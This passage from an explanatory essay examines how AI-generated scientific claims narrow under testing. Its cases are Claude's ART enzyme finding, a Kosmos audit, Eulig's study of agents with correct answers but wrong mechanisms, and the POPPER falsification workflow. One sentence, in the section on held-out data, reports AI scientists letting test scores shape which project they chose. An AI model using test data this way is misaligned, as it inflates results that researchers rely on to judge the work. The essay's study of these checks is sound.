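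Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases and asked them to search for interesting new ones. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), which draws on the company's preprint, reports that 949 agent sessions ran for 21.5 hours without human intervention. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, the agents identified more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, examined about 3,500 more closely and picked the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA. It counted them, measured their spacing and searched the literature before sending a report to the scientists.

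The main evidence that the repeats matter comes from RNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that cells infected by a *Staphylococcus* phage produce large amounts of RNA from the array, in separate units. The agents had found and reanalysed the raw data from a 2022 experiment, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Business Today reports that initial laboratory experiments by Anthropic's scientists also indicate that the array produces short RNAs.

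Yoon and colleagues write that this suggests a system in which different RNAs direct the enzyme. That may be right, but the data show only that the RNAs exist. The claim that the enzyme uses them is an interpretation, the kind of statement on which Kosmos was least reliable. As Infobae notes, the preprint acknowledges that the team did not test whether the enzyme is active or what the system does for the virus.

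#### Could it edit genes?

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the company had found "a molecular machine that we suspect could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Scripps News reported that shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly afterwards. Financial Express ran the headline *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*, omitting Amodei's qualifiers "suspect" and "could".

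Anthropic was more cautious in its formal position, stressing that it was not presenting ART as a new CRISPR system or an established gene-editing technology, according to Business Today. ART's function was unknown, but Amodei's post described a suspected function, and the headline then presented ART as a finished tool.

The suspicion has some basis, since according to Infobae only a handful of known systems combine a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a row of repeats, and all of them cut, copy or paste DNA. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers posted a preprint on similar arrays that it had found next to a different family of enzymes, using a model trained only on DNA. This makes it less likely that the arrangement is peculiar to a few phages. But a similar layout is weak evidence of a similar function, and even a system that copies or pastes DNA in a phage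 may be useless for editing human genes.

Among outside experts, Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and said it deserved further study. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told Scripps News that the results were very interesting but preliminary, and that they showed neither gene editing nor a detailed mechanism.

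Nobody has reported an experiment that tests whether ART could edit genes, so the idea remains a hypothesis, neither confirmed nor refuted. If biochemists purified the enzyme and found that, under a wide range of conditions, it did not use the array's RNAs, that result would seriously weaken the proposed mechanism. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* lists what researchers still have to find out: whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses the RNAs, and what advantage the phage gains. When Anthropic updated its page on 28 October 2026, it still described the function as unknown.

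#### Was it new?

A 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described the enzyme in MarsHill, a giant phage isolated on American pig farms, and had proposed an associated RNA. Anthropic claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the array and the additional protein, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same systems for four years. He had come across the enzymes in 2022, and the group had nicknamed them "jumbotrons". They had known about the repeats for more than a year, he said, and had identified the RNA genes using the same 2022 data that Claude later reanalysed. They had not published any of this, but a company Mestre had consulted for filed a patent application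 in 2023 that included the enzymes.

His account has support from material that The New York Times reviewed, including messages and figures documenting the research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, also told the newspaper that many people in the field knew about these systems.

Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier *published* work on the ART system. This is compatible with what Mestre says, because Claude could have been the first to report the array and the partner gene publicly without being the first to find them. Credit in science usually goes by publication, but "previously unpublished" would describe the finding more accurately than "novel". The agent had looked for earlier descriptions by searching the literature, which could not have revealed an unpublished discovery.

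Mestre's more serious concern was that Claude might have learned about the system from him. He had used Claude for years and had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the jumbotrons with it. Anthropic denied that Claude had learned from him, saying that "Claude was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre told CNN that he could not show that the company had taken his work. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* also says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his research.

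The technical evidence slightly favors Anthropic. In a separate test described by Infobae, the company asked seven of its models to describe the system from the same DNA sequences. The four most capable models spotted the repeats in at least 90% of attempts when the DNA was pasted directly into the prompt. So an agent that happened to read the right stretch of DNA would not have needed Mestre's drafts to see the pattern. But the test does not show why an agent chose that stretch, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Mestre found the overlap striking but conceded that coincidences happen in a field where everyone does much the same things.

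#### How autonomous was the search?

The announcement credited Claude with an autonomous discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". It also described the laboratory's approach as agents working with people at every step. Amodei wrote that Claude had done the work "mostly, though not entirely".

People built the system in which the agents ran, chose reverse transcriptases as the subject, supplied the five examples, reviewed the agents' reports and did all the laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and its lead author came from the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. He considers such agents very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts". According to The Irish Times, the scientists did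 not describe their exact prompts, which would show most directly how far they had steered the search.

Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the agents more credit. He told Scripps News that they received a broad instruction and had to judge for themselves what was interesting, which is a change from asking a model to analyse a given dataset. The session record supports him, since no one had told the agent to look for repeats. The observation is AI-generated by any reasonable standard, although the project as a whole was AI-assisted.

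The agents may not be able to do this reliably. Infobae reports that Anthropic ran the search ten more times with the same system and instructions, and none of those runs found the repeats.

The repeats are in the phage's DNA, where anyone can count them, so the ten misses do not weaken the finding itself, but they do limit what it shows about Claude. The first run is known because it succeeded, so the ten reruns give a fairer estimate of how often such a search works. Ten straight failures are compatible with a success rate close to zero, but also with a rate of about one in four, which would produce them roughly 5% of the time. The misses are also some evidence against Claude having memorised Mestre's result, although a model does not always use what it has learned.

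The test with seven models suggests a reason for the misses. When the models received the same DNA in files, with analysis tools, one model's detection rate fell to 32%. In 39% of those attempts, it never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat. If the agents in the ten later searches also relied on tools instead of reading the sequence, they could easily have missed the array. If so, a small change in instructions might make the search much more reliable, and Anthropic could test this on other known arrays.

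### What narrowed in each case

These four cases are famous because the claims were large and, in most cases, someone objected. Like the best-known mathematical results, they are a selected sample, so they cannot show what share of AI-generated claims narrow under testing, but they can show which part of a claim failed. The table lists the three disputes about ART separately because they ended differently.

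| Original claim | Test or check | Surviving claim | Part that narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The A-Lab made 41 new compounds in 17 days | Chemists reanalysed the diffraction patterns | A robotic laboratory can plan, run and revise syntheses; the compounds' novelty is not established | Novelty, and the identity of some products |
| The AI co-scientist solved in two days what took a decade | Comparison with unpublished experiments and with the papers it had received | It correctly extended published findings | The AI's share |
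| Robin found a novel treatment for dry macular degeneration | Uptake experiments in one line of human retinal cells; earlier research on Rho kinase | Ripasudil is a candidate that increases uptake in those cells | Scope and novelty |
| ART could be a new gene-editing mechanism | RNA measurements; no reported test of editing | The array produces distinct RNAs; its function is unknown | None refuted; the mechanism is untested |
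| Claude was the first to recognise the ART system | Mestre's unpublished records | Anthropic knows of no earlier published description | Novelty |
| Claude discovered ART autonomously | Accounts of the human role; ten repeat searches | An agent spotted the repeats unprompted, in a search that experts set up and that later missed them ten times | The AI's share, and how dependable the search is |

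## Tests that can refute a claim as soon as it is made

The people who announced the A-Lab's 41 compounds and GPT-5's ten Erdős solutions could have run the deciding check on each claim first, because the evidence against it was already available.

A falsifier is a possible result, named beforehand, that would force researchers to withdraw or narrow a claim. An immediate falsifier is one they can look for quickly and at little expense, before they pass the claim on or build on it. For compound K, an immediate falsifier would be finding that just as many cells died in dishes that received only the solvent. A failed trial in patients would also count against a cancer drug, but the trial would take years.

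### Claims that rule something out

In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) compared Einstein's theory of gravitation with Alfred Adler's psychology. Einstein's theory implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars that appear close to the sun during an eclipse should look slightly displaced. If astronomers had established that there was no displacement, the theory would have been refuted. Adler's theory of inferiority feelings could not be refuted in this way, because it could explain both a man who drowns a child (he needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime) and a man who dies trying to save one (he needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue).

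Popper concluded that anyone who looks for confirmations can find them for nearly every theory. He thought they should count only if they come from a risky prediction, one that people who did not know the theory would have expected to fail.

*Falsifiability*, a chapter of Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, gives a more exact definition, calling a theory falsifiable if it contradicts at least one possible statement about a particular observation. Popper calls such statements the theory's potential falsifiers. He distinguishes falsifiability from falsification, which requires a contradictory effect that researchers can reproduce. A few stray observations that contradict a theory do not refute it, because they may be errors.

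By this standard, a bold claim can be better than a cautious one. Any tumour line that reliably survives K contradicts "K kills cancer cells", while almost no result would contradict "K may have anticancer potential". The bold claim is a good hypothesis because researchers can see from it what to test. It becomes an overstatement when someone announces it as a finding before running those tests.

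The biophysicist John Platt turned this idea into a routine in *Strong Inference* (1964). Researchers list several hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, run it, and repeat with the hypotheses that remain. For example, cells treated with K might die because K blocks enzyme E, because it damages the cell membrane, or because the batch contains a toxic impurity. If cells without the gene for E die just as readily, blocking E is not the explanation. If a purified batch has no effect, the impurity probably caused the deaths.

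Such tests can be quick. Platt describes how Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich tested whether certain particle reactions obey mirror symmetry. They thought of the experiment one evening at supper, rearranged their apparatus by midnight, and saw by 4 a.m. that the symmetry fails.

Listing alternatives is also meant to keep researchers from becoming attached to one idea, a concern Platt borrows from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin. The language models in the study by Bao and colleagues seldom proposed that an effect was absent, so someone using an AI scientist may have to add "K does nothing" to the list.

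Platt supports his method with memorable successes from molecular biology and particle physics, but he does not look for fields that used the same method and made little progress, which weakens his evidence. The method also rules out only hypotheses that somebody has thought of, so the one that survives may still be wrong.

### How much a passed test is worth

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Passing a test changes them as follows:

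odds after = odds before × P(pass | true) / P(pass | false)

P(pass | true) is how often true claims pass the test, and P(pass | false) is how often false ones do. When an analyst tried ten analyses of each hypothesis and reported any positive result, the share of findings that were true was 0.22, so the odds of a finding being true were 0.22 / 0.78, or about 0.28.

Suppose such a finding passes a test that false claims pass 90% of the time. Even if true claims always pass, the odds that the finding is true rise by a factor of only 1 / 0.9, and the probability rises from 22% to 24%. A language model that gives nearly every hypothesis a fairly good mark is this kind of test.

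Suppose true claims pass a test 80% of the time and false claims pass it 5% of the time. Passing then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16. Of 100 findings like this one, 22 are true and 78 are false. About 18 of the true ones and 4 of the false ones will pass, so a finding that passes has an 82% chance of being true. About 4 true findings will fail, and a finding that fails still has a 6% chance of being true.

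Passing a second test of the same strength would raise the probability from 82% to almost 99%, but only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. If the second test uses the same dishes, a false claim that passed because of a quirk in those dishes will probably pass again.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo makes a similar demand without assigning probabilities to claims. She writes in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025) that a claim lacks warrant "if little if anything has been done to detect its flaws". A severe test is one that would probably have shown the claim to be wrong if it were.

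Severity depends on the whole procedure, including attempts that nobody reports. Mayo's example is a researcher who tests for significance after 10 observations, then after 20, then after 30, and stops at the first significant result. If the researcher is willing to continue indefinitely, they are certain to find one even if there is no effect. P(pass | false) is then 1, so passing is no evidence of an effect. Searching through ten analyses weakens a test less. It raises P(pass | false) from 0.05 to 0.40, so a positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 2.5 instead of 16.

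Mayo would object to the odds formula because it needs a starting probability, which is usually a guess. Researchers can address this by reporting only the factor of 16 and letting readers supply their own starting odds. Mayo also criticises Bayesian methods, which use such starting probabilities, for ignoring how often a procedure goes wrong. The formula avoids this criticism if P(pass | false) accounts for everything the researchers did to obtain a pass.

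Searching through data can be legitimate, however. Police who compare DNA from a crime scene with a whole database also select the best match from many candidates. Mayo considers this harmless because the crime certainly happened and the matching procedure is reliable. A search for patterns in noise has no known effect to explain, and its procedure is unreliable.

### What a failed test refutes

Researchers cannot derive a prediction from a hypothesis alone. To predict that K will kill a new line of cells, they must also assume that the bottle contains K, that the cells belong to the right line, and that the dye used to mark dead cells works. If the cells seem to survive, researchers can conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false. The Duhem–Quine objection, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine, therefore implies that no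 experiment can force anyone to give up a particular hypothesis.

Popper discussed a similar objection and conceded the logical point, but he replied that researchers should decide not to save a theory by reinterpreting it, redefining its terms or doubting the experimenter. They may add or change an auxiliary assumption only if this makes the whole system easier to test. A critic can therefore legitimately blame the dye for K's failure if they then test the dye, but merely saying that the dye must have failed makes the claim about K harder to refute.

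To see how much the objection matters, suppose the dye fails in 30% of experiments, making every compound in them seem harmless. In the test with the factor of 16, a failed result would then reduce the probability of the claim from 22% to 11%, instead of to 6%. Adding some dishes with a drug known to kill these cells, called a positive control, would reveal when the dye had failed and restore most of the test's ability to refute the claim.

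A wrong assumption can make a false claim pass a test, although philosophers usually raise the objection about failed tests. If the solvent kills all the treated cells in 30% of experiments, a pass raises the claim's probability from 22% to only 42%, instead of the 82% it would reach with a harmless solvent. Researchers can detect this problem by treating some dishes with solvent alone.

### Narrowing that explains and narrowing that rescues

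Researchers may be right to narrow a claim that fails a test, but they may also narrow it only to avoid giving it up. Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his philosophy of science as a radical revision of Popper's criterion.

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples. One old conjecture holds that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame, a solid with a hole through it, can have 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0.

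A defender of the conjecture can reply that a picture frame is not a proper solid, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. Another response, exception-barring, restricts the conjecture to safe cases, for example by excluding frames. Neither explains why the conjecture fails for the frame. Lakatos preferred to look for the step of the proof that breaks down. The proof removes one face and stretches the rest flat, which works for a cube but not for a frame. If mathematicians make that step a condition of the theorem, they can explain why the frame fails and predict which other solids will fail.

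According to a passage quoted in *lakatos as dialectical realist* (2009), a blog post on the philosophy of mathematics, such counterexamples can become new examples and open new fields of inquiry. In this case, a solid with two holes gives −2, so the number that seemed to refute the conjecture turned out to indicate how many holes a solid has.

In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos similarly accepts a new empirical theory only if it has "corroborated excess empirical content", meaning that it predicts more than its predecessor or rival and some of the extra predictions have come true.

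Suppose K kills cells from only 10 of 30 further tumour lines. The claim "K works in some tumours" would fit almost any result, including this one. But if all ten lines carry a certain mutation and the other twenty do not, researchers can claim that K kills cells with that mutation. That claim predicts that K will kill untested lines that carry the mutation, and that repairing the mutation will protect the cells. With thousands of genes, some mutation may separate the ten lines from the twenty by chance, so the narrower claim has to pass these new tests before it counts as an improvement.

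### Five immediate falsifiers

The table lists five checks that are often easy enough to run before announcing a claim. An AI agent with access to the data can do several of them by itself.

| Check | How to apply it to compound K | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Measure K's effect in dishes that played no part in choosing K | Chance findings and effects inflated by selection | Faults shared by all the dishes |
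| Null model | Shuffle the compound labels thousands of times and repeat the analysis | Patterns that the analysis would also find in noise | Biases that the shuffling does not imitate |
| Negative control | Give some cells only the solvent | Effects of something other than K | A scope that is too broad |
| Changed conditions | Try another tumour line or dose | A scope that is too broad, or a mechanism that predicts the wrong result | A wrong mechanism that makes the same prediction |
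| Recomputation by another route | Count the surviving cells with a different method | Software errors and misleading measures | Bad luck in the original sample |

A null model has to repeat the entire search. If the system chose K because it had the largest effect of 2,000 compounds, researchers should compare that effect with the largest one in each shuffled dataset. Comparing it with the effect of one randomly chosen compound would make almost any top-ranked compound look impressive.

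Held-out data lose their value when people use them repeatedly. Mayo describes how machine-learning competitions therefore split the test data. Participants see their scores on one part during the contest, and a hidden part decides the final ranking. She reports that the philosopher Ben Jantzen argued that the visible scores allow something like p-hacking, but the computer scientist Ben Recht said he does not see this happening in practice. The AI scientists tested by Luo and colleagues did let test scores influence which project they selected, which supports Jantzen's concern in the case of these systems.

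Pasteur's work on spontaneous generation, another of Platt's examples, shows how a control can refute a claim. To test whether bacteria falling into his flasks were spoiling the contents, Pasteur bent the necks into an S shape. If the contents had still spoiled as quickly as in straight-necked flasks, falling bacteria could not have been the cause.

Standard checks like these also help because it can be difficult to invent a test that could refute a claim. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) tested whether language models could find counterexamples to incorrect solutions of programming problems. It found that refuting a subtly wrong solution can be harder for a model than solving the problem correctly. Current models are much stronger, but this is still a reason not to rely only on tests an agent invents itself.

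#### Claims about what the AI contributed

None of the five checks shows whether a result is new or whether the AI worked it out. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) argues that claims of AI reasoning fail Popper's requirement altogether, because outsiders cannot search the training data for an earlier version of the result, developers keep updating the models, and announcements usually omit the transcripts and failed attempts. Mossel wants developers to publish the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model, and the full record of prompts and responses.

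Such claims are falsifiable by Popper's definition, since a near-copy of the result in the training data would contradict them, but only the developer can look for one. Outsiders can still refute a claim of novelty by finding an earlier publication, as they did with the ten Erdős problems.

But finding nothing in such a search is weak evidence that a result is new. Mossel describes users who ask a model whether a result is known and declare it new when the model reports finding nothing. If a search would find an earlier version of a known result 60% of the time, for example, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the result is new by at most 2.5. Searches are especially likely to miss earlier versions in another language or notation. Mossel considers the transcript the easiest of the four items to control, but even a complete transcript would not show whether the result was in the model's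 training data.

### Kosmos against random genes

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three hypotheses Kosmos proposed about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They rebuilt each analysis from the public dataset Kosmos used, then repeated it thousands of times with randomly chosen genes in place of the ones Kosmos picked. If random genes predict the outcome equally well, the data give no reason to prefer Kosmos's genes.

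Ordinary significance tests can miss this problem because the activity of many genes in a tumour rises and falls together. Nusrat and Nusrat cite a 2011 study by Venet and colleagues, which found that most random gene signatures are significantly associated with breast cancer outcomes.

| Kosmos's hypothesis | Sample | Observed result | Random choices that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
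| Five DNA-damage genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | Rank correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation represses one group of genes | 16 breast-cancer lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | 16 breast-cancer lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
| A 12-gene score predicts when prostate cancer returns | 248 patients | Concordance index 0.613 | 1.7% |
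| The same 12-gene score | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

OGT and CDO1 were two parts of the same hypothesis. Nusrat and Nusrat concluded that Kosmos had produced one well-supported discovery (CDO1), one uncertain result (the 12-gene score) and one false result (the p53 hypothesis).

#### CDO1: supported, but on reused data

For the CDO1 test, Nusrat and Nusrat took the 250 genes whose response to radiation varied most between the cell lines and grouped them by similarity. They then tested whether lines with more CDO1 activity before irradiation activated one of these groups more strongly afterwards. Only 39 of 10,000 random genes showed a correlation of 0.70 or stronger in either direction.

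That figure is less impressive than it would be for a gene chosen in advance, because Kosmos had already analysed the same 16 lines. In pure noise, about 26 of 10,000 genes would correlate this strongly across 16 samples, so a search of thousands of genes would probably find some like CDO1. Nusrat and Nusrat report that Kosmos also drew on the literature about metabolism and stress. The evidence is stronger the more Kosmos relied on that literature rather than on the correlation itself.

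The activated genes are also typical of cell lines from the basal-like subtype of breast cancer. CDO1 might therefore mark the subtype and have nothing to do with radiation. Testing the correlation within basal-like lines would check this, and testing it in new cell lines would show whether it was due to chance. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused Kosmos's data and that their analyses can't establish causes.

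#### The prostate score: two measures that disagree

The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher risk score relapsed first. Guessing gives 0.5, so 0.613 is modestly better than chance, although only 1.7% of 5,000 random signatures matched it. The hazard ratio of 2.46 means that each one-unit increase in the score multiplies the risk of relapse at any time by 2.46. This ratio was significant by the usual test (p = 0.007), but more than a third of the random signatures had an effect at least as large.

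These results need not conflict. The hazard ratio depends on how widely a score varies between patients. If a random score varies by only a tenth of a unit, a full unit is a very large difference, so the ratio can be large even if the score predicts poorly. Nusrat and Nusrat do not describe putting the scores on a common scale, so the concordance index is probably the fairer comparison. Their overall verdict of "uncertain" is still reasonable, because Kosmos had developed the score on the same patients. But they go too far in the other direction when they conclude in their abstract that the score captures no prognostic signal.

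#### Four cell lines cannot refute much

The protein p53 switches on genes that help a cell respond to damage. Kosmos generated the hypothesis that cell lines with more active DNA-damage genes before irradiation would differ from other lines in how strongly p53 responds afterwards. In the four available lines, the correlation was weak and negative, and Nusrat and Nusrat declared the hypothesis refuted.

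No result of their test could have supported the claim at the 5% threshold, because four lines can be ranked in only 24 orders. Even if Kosmos's five genes had ranked them perfectly, random genes would have produced that order or its exact reverse about 2 times in 24, or 8% of the time. In the published result, 75.6% of the random gene sets gave a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.40, which is close to the 75% (18 of 24 orders) expected from this count.

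The hypothesis would have failed this test whether it was true or false, so the failure doesn't change the odds that it is true. The negative sign is slight evidence against the hypothesis if Kosmos predicted a positive relation, but 9 of the 24 possible orders give a correlation of −0.40 or lower. The hypothesis is therefore unsupported, but not refuted. Researchers would need about 14 cell lines to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7.

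The audit showed that Kosmos had presented an attractive biological explanation for a pattern that most random gene sets could match. But three hypotheses from one field are too few to estimate how often Kosmos is right.

### The right result for the wrong reason

*Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) relies mainly on changed conditions and recomputation. Eulig, a physicist at Harvard, ran 28 episodes in which an AI agent used a simulation to look for a way to tell two kinds of particle apart. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in 20 episodes, Gemini 2.5 Flash in four, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in four.

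The simulated detector is a single light sensor buried in ice. Muons and electrons pass it at a chosen distance and emit flashes of Cherenkov light, which charged particles produce when they move through a material faster than light does. A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so the light that reaches the sensor directly comes from one short stretch of its path. These photons arrive almost together, and a few others arrive later. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

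#### Two ways to measure the flash

The early-photon fraction is the share of a flash that arrives within a short time W of the first photon:

early fraction = photons arriving less than W after the first / all photons in the flash

With W at about 1 nanosecond, the average fraction at 10 metres was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. Muons also had the higher fraction in every run at 17 and 20 metres. At 25 metres, only about four photons arrive per flash, and single runs become unreliable.

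The obvious alternative is σ, the standard deviation of the arrival times. It is almost the same for both particles at 10 metres, and larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres. A few late photons cause most of the spread. When Eulig removed the latest 5% of photons from each flash at 25 metres, the muons' average σ fell from 11.4 to 5.0 nanoseconds. An agent that attributes the muons' larger σ to the length of their path has therefore found a difference that exists at some distances but explained it incorrectly.

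#### What the agents did

Claude received each prompt five times, and each Gemini model received it once. One prompt was an open question. Another listed five steps, including a section on what could be wrong with the conclusions. A third gave the early-photon formula and the physics behind it. The last included the false statement that electrons have the higher early fraction.

All five Claude agents given the formula used it correctly and warned that it was unreliable at 25 metres. None of the five given the open question chose the formula as their main measure. All five given the false statement rejected it after looking at the data.

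Eulig counted an episode as a correct answer with a wrong mechanism if the agent's result held up at the distances it had presented as evidence, but its explanation contradicted its own data or extended too far beyond them. Seven of the 28 episodes met this definition, four with Claude and three with Gemini. Eulig classed another episode as a plain failure because Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed an almost complete separation at 10 metres although its measure did little better than chance.

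Three of the seven came from Claude's open-ended episodes. These agents calculated the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each flash's total duration. At 10 metres this was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper burst at the start. But an electron flash contains about eight times as many photons, so it is more likely to include a few that arrive very late. These late photons lengthen the total duration, which puts most of the flash in its first quarter.

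The other four agents relied on σ. The table shows the spread that each one found in its own runs, in nanoseconds.

| Agent and prompt | Claim | 10 m: muon / electron | 20 m: muon / electron | 25 m: muon / electron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, false statement | The muon's path spreads its light over 10–15 ns | 6.73 / 6.52 | Muons wider | Muons wider |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, five steps | Electron light is more spread out at every distance | 4.73 / 5.68 | 10.25 / 9.10 | 8.84 / 6.61 |
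| Gemini 2.5 Pro, five steps | Muon light is more spread out because of its geometry | 4.27 / 5.98 | 10.24 / 8.35 | 11.89 / 6.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, false statement | Muon light is more spread out, which makes σ a robust measure | 8.30 / 6.90 | 12.32 / 5.94 | 8.04 / 8.89 |

With the five-step prompt, Claude made no such errors in its five episodes, but Gemini made them in both of its episodes. The prompt still did not lead Claude to the best measure. Four of the five agents gave up on arrival times and chose the number of photons or a statistical combination of measures.

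#### Two checks that flagged all seven

For the σ cases, Eulig tested the agent's explanation under changed conditions, at a distance the agent had not used to justify it. The check derives from the explanation which particle should have the larger value at that distance, then compares this prediction with a simulation. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's claim that electron light is more spread out everywhere fails at 20 metres. In all four cases, the agent's own results already contained the contradictory numbers.

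The three other cases needed recomputation. Eulig calculated the early-photon fraction from the same data with a fixed window of 1 nanosecond. The fraction was higher for muons, so the electrons did not have the sharper start. This check requires someone to know a sound measure already, so it is more useful for auditing known physics than for a new problem. The changed-conditions check needs only the agent's claim and a trustworthy simulation.

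Together the two checks flagged all seven cases, but Eulig designed them after classifying the episodes, so this result doesn't show how often they would catch new cases. Eulig was also the only person who classified the episodes. The study used one simulated detector, five Claude episodes per prompt and a different software setup for Gemini, so it shows that these errors occur but not how common they are. A wrong explanation may also pass the checks if it predicts the right result at the distance tested.

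The study does not measure how often the checks would flag a sound explanation, but its data suggest that this could happen often with small runs. Each run simulated only 50 particles. When Gemini 2.5 Flash called σ robust, its run at 25 metres contradicted the claim by showing a larger spread for electron light. This was a chance fluctuation, since muons have the larger spread at that distance in Eulig's pooled runs. The explanation was still wrong, because late photons cause the spread, but the result that triggered the flag was not a reproducible effect, which Popper required for a refutation.

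The early-photon fraction, the best available measure, would have fared worse at 25 metres. In 11 of 26 runs there, muons did not have a higher fraction than electrons, so a check based on one run would have flagged the measure about two times in five. Pooling about 500 particles of each kind still gave 0.428 for muons and 0.418 for electrons, too close to separate. At 17 or 20 metres, muons had the higher fraction in every run, so the same check would have passed the measure each time.

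## Workflows built around falsification

The AI systems had already finished their work when people compared Kosmos's genes with random ones and checked the explanations of Eulig's agents. A workflow can instead include attempts to refute claims from the start and accept only the claims that pass. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built an early system of this kind, a set of language-model agents called POPPER after the philosopher.

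### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

The user states a hypothesis in plain words, for example that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The null hypothesis is that it does not. Each round of testing has four steps.

1. A design agent proposes a test. It might look for a correlation between the activity of ZAP70 and that of interleukin-2 genes, with the null sub-hypothesis that there is none. The agent sees the names of the available tables and columns, but not the data.
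2. A relevance checker, also a language model, rates how strongly the null sub-hypothesis follows from the main null hypothesis. POPPER discards the test if the rating is too low.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis code and reports a p-value.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds.

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no effect. POPPER calculates it as

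e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5 / √p. A p-value of 0.25 then gives an e-value of 1 and leaves the product unchanged. Smaller p-values raise the product and larger ones lower it, but no single test can reduce it by more than half.

POPPER accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the Type I error rate the user will tolerate. With α = 0.1, the product has to reach 10. If it falls short, POPPER designs another test, with a maximum of three or five tests in the published experiments.

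The rule works like a series of fair bets. Someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching $10. If the null hypothesis is true, each test is at best a fair bet, so POPPER can stop at any point without raising its error rate above 10%. Mayo's researcher, who keeps testing until a result is significant, has no such protection. This protection requires a stricter threshold. A single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 or lower to reach 10, although two tests with p-values of 0.025 will reach it together.

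The table follows the ZAP70 hypothesis through four rounds. The first two published products fit κ = 0.5.

| Round | Test | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does ZAP70's activity correlate with that of interleukin-2 pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do DNA variants that affect ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway in immune cells? | none | 0.5 (inferred) | 1.33 (inferred) |
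| 4 | Do rare ZAP70 variants go with differences in immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The third test produced no p-value. The final product of 30.78 implies that POPPER counted this failure as 0.5, as though the p-value had been 1. Leaving the test out would have given about 61. Counting it is more cautious, and the product exceeds 10 either way.

### Three assumptions behind the guarantee

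Huang and colleagues prove that the error rate stays at or below α if three assumptions hold.

The first is that if the main null hypothesis is true, every null sub-hypothesis is also true. The second ZAP70 test arguably violates this. ZAP70 is active mainly in T cells and a few other immune cells, and T cells also produce interleukin-2. Tissues that contain many T cells could therefore show high activity of both even if ZAP70 had no influence on interleukin-2. Without that test, the product would have been about 5.8, too low for acceptance. Biologists already know that ZAP70 helps activate T cells, so the conclusion is probably right, but a similar test could support a false claim about another T-cell gene.

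The second assumption is that each e-value is still valid given everything the agents have already seen. The agents must not choose a test based on knowledge of its result, so the design agent sees only table and column names. Their training must also have been independent of the data, which is hard to ensure when the data come from public resources such as GTEx, a database of gene activity in human tissues. A model trained on a paper that reports a chance association in GTEx may propose the test that reproduces it.

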